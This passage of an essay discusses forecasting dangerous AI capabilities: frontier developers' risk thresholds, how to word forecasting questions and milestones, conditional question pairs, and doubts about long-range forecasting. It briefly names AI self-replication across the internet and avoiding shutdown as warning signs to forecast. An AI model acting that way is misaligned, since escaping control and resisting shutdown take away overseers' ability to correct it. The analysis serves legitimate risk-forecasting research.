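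More tests of that kind would not have removed the uncertainty, because a model's good score doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work with its help. The most direct test would be to ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, which no responsible company would do. Researchers can use harmless substitutes, but then they have to judge how well the results apply to dangerous pathogens.

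Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's biological threshold. It had not established that the model had done so. Forecasting a company's official risk levels therefore depends partly on predicting how cautious the company will be.

### Words or a measured trend?

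How early a threshold gives warning depends more on how much evidence the developer demands than on whether the threshold contains a number. OpenAI acted before it had proof that its model was dangerous, and Anthropic's acceleration threshold allows the same by including expected progress. Without that clause, the warning would come late, because a new model's scores reflect research that people and AI have already done. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. Statistical methods for detecting a change in trend, such as Ho and colleagues', add further delay.

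Outsiders were poorly placed to predict this. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The best evidence included scores from models that Anthropic used internally and hadn't released.

The biological threshold is easier for outsiders to investigate than the acceleration threshold, because they can test a model themselves once it is on sale. They may need special access to get past its safeguards, and they still have to judge whether a good score means the model would really help a novice. But they don't need the company's records of staffing, computing power and research productivity, which are essential for investigating the acceleration threshold. Anthropic decides how much of those records anyone else can publish.

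The numerical threshold did help METR challenge Anthropic. When the August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, METR calculated 1.97 and objected that "about 2" would have been more informative. Nobody can calculate in the same way whether help is "meaningful". A numerical threshold gives a reviewer with access a specific claim to check, even if the measurements are too imprecise to settle a close case.

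Companies can redefine both milestone and trend thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its persuasion category and removed help to experts from its definition of "High" biological capability. Anthropic reworded its acceleration threshold in April 2026 after readers found it unclear, and considers the change a clarification. Both companies publish their revisions, so outsiders can see when the text changes. It is harder for outsiders to notice when a company keeps the text but changes the index or baseline it uses.

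Each time Anthropic assesses the threshold, it could publish the index, the models included, the baseline rate and its forecast. It could redact the research methods behind the scores and still let outsiders repeat the main calculation. They could then tell whether a different answer came from faster progress or from a change in how Anthropic measured it.

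## How should a forecasting question be written?

Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They estimated that about 4% of the questions written by their own system of AI agents need annulling. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. An expert checked 100 of the system's questions and annulled three, all because of missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the permitted sources never published the other two figures.

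Naming a second source could prevent some of these failures, and Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend doing so. Bosse and colleagues' system drafted 14,073 questions, checked each for ambiguity, quality and whether someone could find the answer, and kept 1,499.

### Choosing a milestone

A milestone meant to warn of dangerous AI has to come early enough for people to act on it. It should also require the capability of concern and be hard to reach through narrow shortcuts, and outsiders should be able to check whether it has been met.

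The first time an AI does something is often a poor milestone because a fluke can satisfy it. In 1984 a program called Racter wrote a published book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. Readers were interested mainly because a program had written it, so the first book by an AI was not evidence that AI could write well.

Shortcuts matter most when the capability is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has a dangerous capability, and that a milestone would happen 90% of the time if AI has the capability and 20% of the time if it doesn't. When the milestone happens, the chance that AI has the capability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. If stricter criteria cut the false alarms from 20% to 2%, that chance rises to 83%.

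Requiring a success rate is one way to make the criteria stricter. If a milestone required only one accepted change to open-source software, an AI could meet it by correcting a spelling mistake. A better milestone would take a random sample of open requests from many projects and require the maintainers to accept the AI's solutions to half of them. But this test gets harder as AI improves, because developers will use AI to resolve the easier requests first. Freezing the sample would prevent that, though the solutions might then leak into training data.

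Some milestones depend less on what AI can do than on whether anyone tries. For the Angry Birds milestone in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, few teams cared about the yearly contest and performance declined, so the date mostly depended on whether someone with enough money and skill would take it up. To address this problem, a question about a school mathematics exam could also resolve YES if a council of experts judged it 95% likely that a competent lab would succeed if it tried. This avoids waiting for a test that nobody runs, but it makes the answer depend on the experts' judgment.

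An early warning also can't fully meet the other criteria. An event that requires the dangerous capability can't happen before the capability exists. An AI copying itself across the internet would be strong evidence but a late warning. Success at the same task in a sealed test environment would come earlier, but the AI might still fail against real defenses. Forecasters can ask about both and treat the sealed test as the warning.

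Metaculus recommends checking a draft with the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future would know how it resolves. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because people would disagree about what counts as such a goal. The test catches vague wording but not a poor choice of event, which *Types of specification problems in forecasting* treats as a separate fault. For example, a clairvoyant in 1980 could have confirmed that a program would soon publish a book, but that event was a poor measure of progress toward dangerous AI.

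The guidelines also allow only Metaculus' administrators to resolve questions. The version of the stronger AGI question that let its author choose two fellow judges would break that rule. Under another rule, a question is rejected if it would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough. Questions about dangerous AI will often need that exception, because the evidence may be a long technical report.

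In a call for ideas, Metaculus proposed an annual AGI benchmarking event that would meet several of these criteria. The organizers would change the tasks every year without telling developers in advance, which would make the tasks harder to train for. Forecasters would get an answer within a year, and systems would get a score for generality instead of being labeled "general" or "not general". However, new tasks would make scores from different years hard to compare unless the organizers also retested older models.

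A commenter associated with Rethink Priorities, a research organization, worried that a well-publicized score would encourage developers to try to raise it and so speed up AI development. At least three colleagues shared this worry, all with low confidence. Metaculus called the concern valid and said it should not go ahead without considering the consequences. A less publicized test would carry less of this risk, but it would also give developers less reason to take part.

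### Writing a metric question

A metric question should name the version of the benchmark, as Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* RE-Bench tasks does in its title. That question also assigns a score exactly on a boundary to the higher answer. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) specifies which column of which web page to read, at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time, and how to handle ties and company mergers.

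The question also needs to specify which version of the analysis method will be used. A correction as large as the 20% cut in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) would lower an 18-hour horizon to 14.4 hours. The answer to "Will the horizon exceed 16 hours?" would then change from yes to no, even though the models were the same.

A question about software tasks also has to specify the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026. Even the low end of that range is about 14 times METR's estimate for the leading model at the time.

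Rules about tools and computing power matter because more attempts can raise a score. AI Digest's survey for 2026, whose rules Manifold reproduces, bars systems from submitting many answers and having a grader pick the best, because human programmers can't do that. It also limits an AI's costs to what people would have been paid for the same work. Suppose hiring someone would cost $100 for the easiest of ten tasks, $200 for the next, and so on up to $1,000. An AI that solves six may spend up to $4,500, which is $2,100 for the six cheapest tasks plus $600 for each of the four it fails.

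The survey gives Eli Lifland the final say on how its questions resolve. Lifland also publishes forecasts of AI progress, and he stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard because he had the same role there. A judge with no public forecast would be better, though it may be hard to find one who knows the subject as well.

Every metric question needs a rule for what happens if the benchmark changes or disappears. AI Digest's survey switches to a new METR suite if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* instead allows annulment if METR stops publishing a comparable figure. Annulment tends to exclude outcomes with fast progress, because METR is most likely to stop when AI improves too fast for its tasks.

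Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 50% chance, and METR has a 40% chance of publishing a usable figure if progress is fast and an 80% chance if it is slow. The question then has a 60% chance of resolving, about what METR's staff gave for the 2026 horizon question. Among the cases where it resolves, progress is fast only 0.2/0.6 = 33% of the time. Annulled questions aren't scored, so the forecaster should answer 33% despite believing 50%. Anyone who reads the forecast as a prediction about AI will underestimate the chance of fast progress.

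Letting a question resolve in part reduces this bias. If METR can establish only that a model's time horizon is above 16 hours, a question with several thresholds can resolve YES for every threshold up to 16 hours and use another source for the higher ones.

A forecasting question should ask for ranges and leave the ends open if the result could fall outside them. Organizers should also record when each person answered, because later forecasters may have seen important results that earlier ones hadn't. In the 2025 survey, Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st among all 413 forecasters but eighth among the 138 who, like him, answered before OpenAI announced o3, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

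### Combining milestones and metrics

Asking about several thresholds on one metric provides much more information than asking a single yes/no question. Manifold's market for August 2026 uses thresholds that match different rates of progress. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2.28 hours, a doubling time of seven months leads to eight hours, 5.3 months to 12 hours and 3.7 months to 24 hours. The price of each threshold is therefore also a forecast about the trend. However, the same measurement settles every threshold, so ten correct forecasts are not ten independent successes.

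When no single event captures a concept, forecasters can ask about several related milestones. Metaculus suggests replacing "Will the US decline as a world power?" with questions about its economic rank, currency and debt. The milestones have to cover different abilities. A robot that had mastered skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming might seem close to mastering every Olympic sport but still be unable to play on a team.

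A conditional question tests whether a metric predicts an event. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which forecasters give the probability of a "child" event twice, once assuming that a "parent" event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast for the case that occurs.

Suppose the parent is the 50% horizon reaching a work month by the end of 2027, and the child is AI running most of a leading company's research by the end of 2028. Two forecasters might answer like this:

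| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the horizon reaches a work month | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of automated research if it does | 40% | 28% |
| Chance of automated research if it doesn't | 10% | 28% |
| Overall chance of automated research | 28% | 28% |

A thinks the horizon is a useful warning and B thinks it is irrelevant, but separate questions wouldn't show this difference, because A's overall probability of automated research is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%, the same as B's. If the horizon reaches a work month and automated research follows, A's Brier score is 0.36 and B's is 0.52. If the horizon reaches a work month but automated research doesn't follow, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.08.

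A single pair can't show who is right. Even if A's probabilities are exactly correct, it would take about 50 independent pairs like this one for the evidence to favor A by 20 to 1 on average. Forecasters could gather that much evidence sooner by using nearer thresholds and smaller events, such as whether models that reach an 80-hour horizon can also do a particular job at Epoch AI. A strong link would not show that longer horizons cause automation, but they could still be a warning sign of it.

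The same numbers can be used to measure how informative the parent is. A expects a Brier score of 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.202 before learning about the horizon and 0.180 afterward. This reduction is about 11% of the improvement A would get from knowing the outcome itself.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a similar percentage to rate questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters how much each result would change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites.

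Even so, the best question reached only 6.3% of the maximum, and it was about AI causing large-scale deaths, which would be a late warning. The best popular question reached 0.28%. These figures measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, not whether the events predict extinction. The method also took a lot of resources, and the team recommends writing only one or two questions per interview. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative indicators so that more people can answer.

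A good conditional question may also settle only a small part of a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would bring their views together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between them. Progress in many other AI capabilities, which metric questions often track, mattered less to both sides.

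### "When will AI automate AI research?"

This question fails the clairvoyance test because "automate" could mean writing most of the code or replacing every researcher. A better version combines a threshold series with an observable event:

| | Threshold series | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will a model released by December 31, 2027 have a 50% time horizon of at least 80, 160, 320, 640 or 1,280 hours? | Will a credible report confirm that AI ran most of a leading developer's research for any three months ending by December 31, 2028? |
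| What counts | METR's task suite, tools and fitting method as of November 20, 2026. The AI may cost no more than people doing the same work | At least half of the computing power for research experiments goes to projects in which AI chooses the question, designs the experiments and interprets the results. People may only set broad goals, approve spending or stop a project |
| Which developers | Any | Any with a model in the top ten of Epoch AI's capability index during those three months |
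| Source | Horizons that METR publishes by March 31, 2028 | A report by METR or another outside evaluator with staff-level access, published by March 31, 2029 |
| Fallback | A successor suite on which METR has retested at least ten older models, then Epoch AI's index, converted to hours by a formula fixed when the question opens | The developer's own figure, under the same definition, in a risk report or a filing to investors by the same date |
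| If both fail | YES for any threshold that METR says a model has passed. Annul the rest | NO |

Each threshold in the series is double the one before. Going from 40 hours in November 2026 to 160 hours by the end of 2027 would require a doubling time of about 6.7 months. Reaching 320 hours by then would require a doubling time of about 4.4 months, and reaching 640 hours would require about 3.3 months. The 160-hour threshold, roughly a work month, can also serve as the parent in a conditional pair with the event.

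The 50% threshold applies to computing power because a company could otherwise reach it by giving AI hundreds of tiny projects. The event also requires confirmation, so the question resolves NO if AI runs most of a company's research in secret, and the title should not suggest that secret use counts. Coding uplift would be closer to what people mean by faster research, but the estimates that Lifland and colleagues cite vary so widely that the answer would depend on which measure the judge picked.

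The rewritten question still misses a lot. Companies without an outside evaluator, including some abroad, may never publish the evidence. AI could use half of the computing power on routine experiments while people still come up with the important ideas, or it could run most research without speeding up progress. The event may also happen too late to serve as a warning, and adding thresholds of 10% and 25% of computing power would help. Finally, automated research may be organized differently from today's research. Nuño Sempere makes the same point about restaurants in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*: an owner might design a new menu that machines can cook instead of automating the old one.

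### Sempere's doubts about forecasting

Sempere's essay raises broader doubts that better wording can't always resolve. One is that people who forecast the next few months well may be bad at forecasting decades. For example, assuming that "things change more slowly than you think" works well for short-term questions but could be disastrous for AI.

The evidence on long-range forecasts is thin. Sempere cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which expert accuracy fell toward chance after five years. He also cites a later study in which experts' 25-year forecasts of slow-moving political variables had a Brier score of 0.07. That score is less impressive if the events were rare, since always answering 8% for events that happen 8% of the time would score about the same. Conditional pairs can test individual steps toward a distant outcome, but not the forecast of the outcome itself.

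Sempere's complaint that AI forecasts rarely inform decisions is easier to answer. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ran a workshop in which forecasters and subject experts used scenarios for 2030 to look for the most effective policies. An AI developer could go further by saying in advance which safeguards it will add if a question about a threshold resolves YES.

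Imprecise concepts are a problem for metrics as well as milestones. Sempere's example is the number of computing operations per dollar. This number depends on the numerical precision of the operations, and the dollar amount is unclear when a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. Careful definitions and bundles of questions help, but both take work. Bosse and colleagues' system shows that AI can now do some of it.

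*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI forecasters roughly match the best people. AI forecasters also weaken the objection that most forecasters are unpaid hobbyists who spend little time on each question. In Bosse and colleagues' tests, having an AI first research three to five smaller questions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The questions in those tests resolved within about three months, so the result doesn't remove Sempere's doubt about long-range forecasts.

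Questions about catastrophe have problems that no resolution rule can remove. Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction, and a prize for predicting unimaginable wealth would be worth little to the winner. A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it describes. If a forecast of a 40% risk persuades a government to act and the catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecast will count against the forecasters, even though it may have been accurate when they made it.

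Sempere's most fundamental doubt is whether forecasters have thought of what will happen. Few people who worried about AI predicted the rise of language models, so most could not have written good questions about them. Interviewing people with different views brings in more possibilities, and an open-ended range allows for a surprising number, but neither can supply an idea that nobody has had. Sempere doesn't conclude that people should give up on forecasting, and in the same year published a long list of *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023). The alternatives may be worse. Scenario planning, for example, can assume even more about the future and may give planners no way to notice that all their scenarios are wrong.
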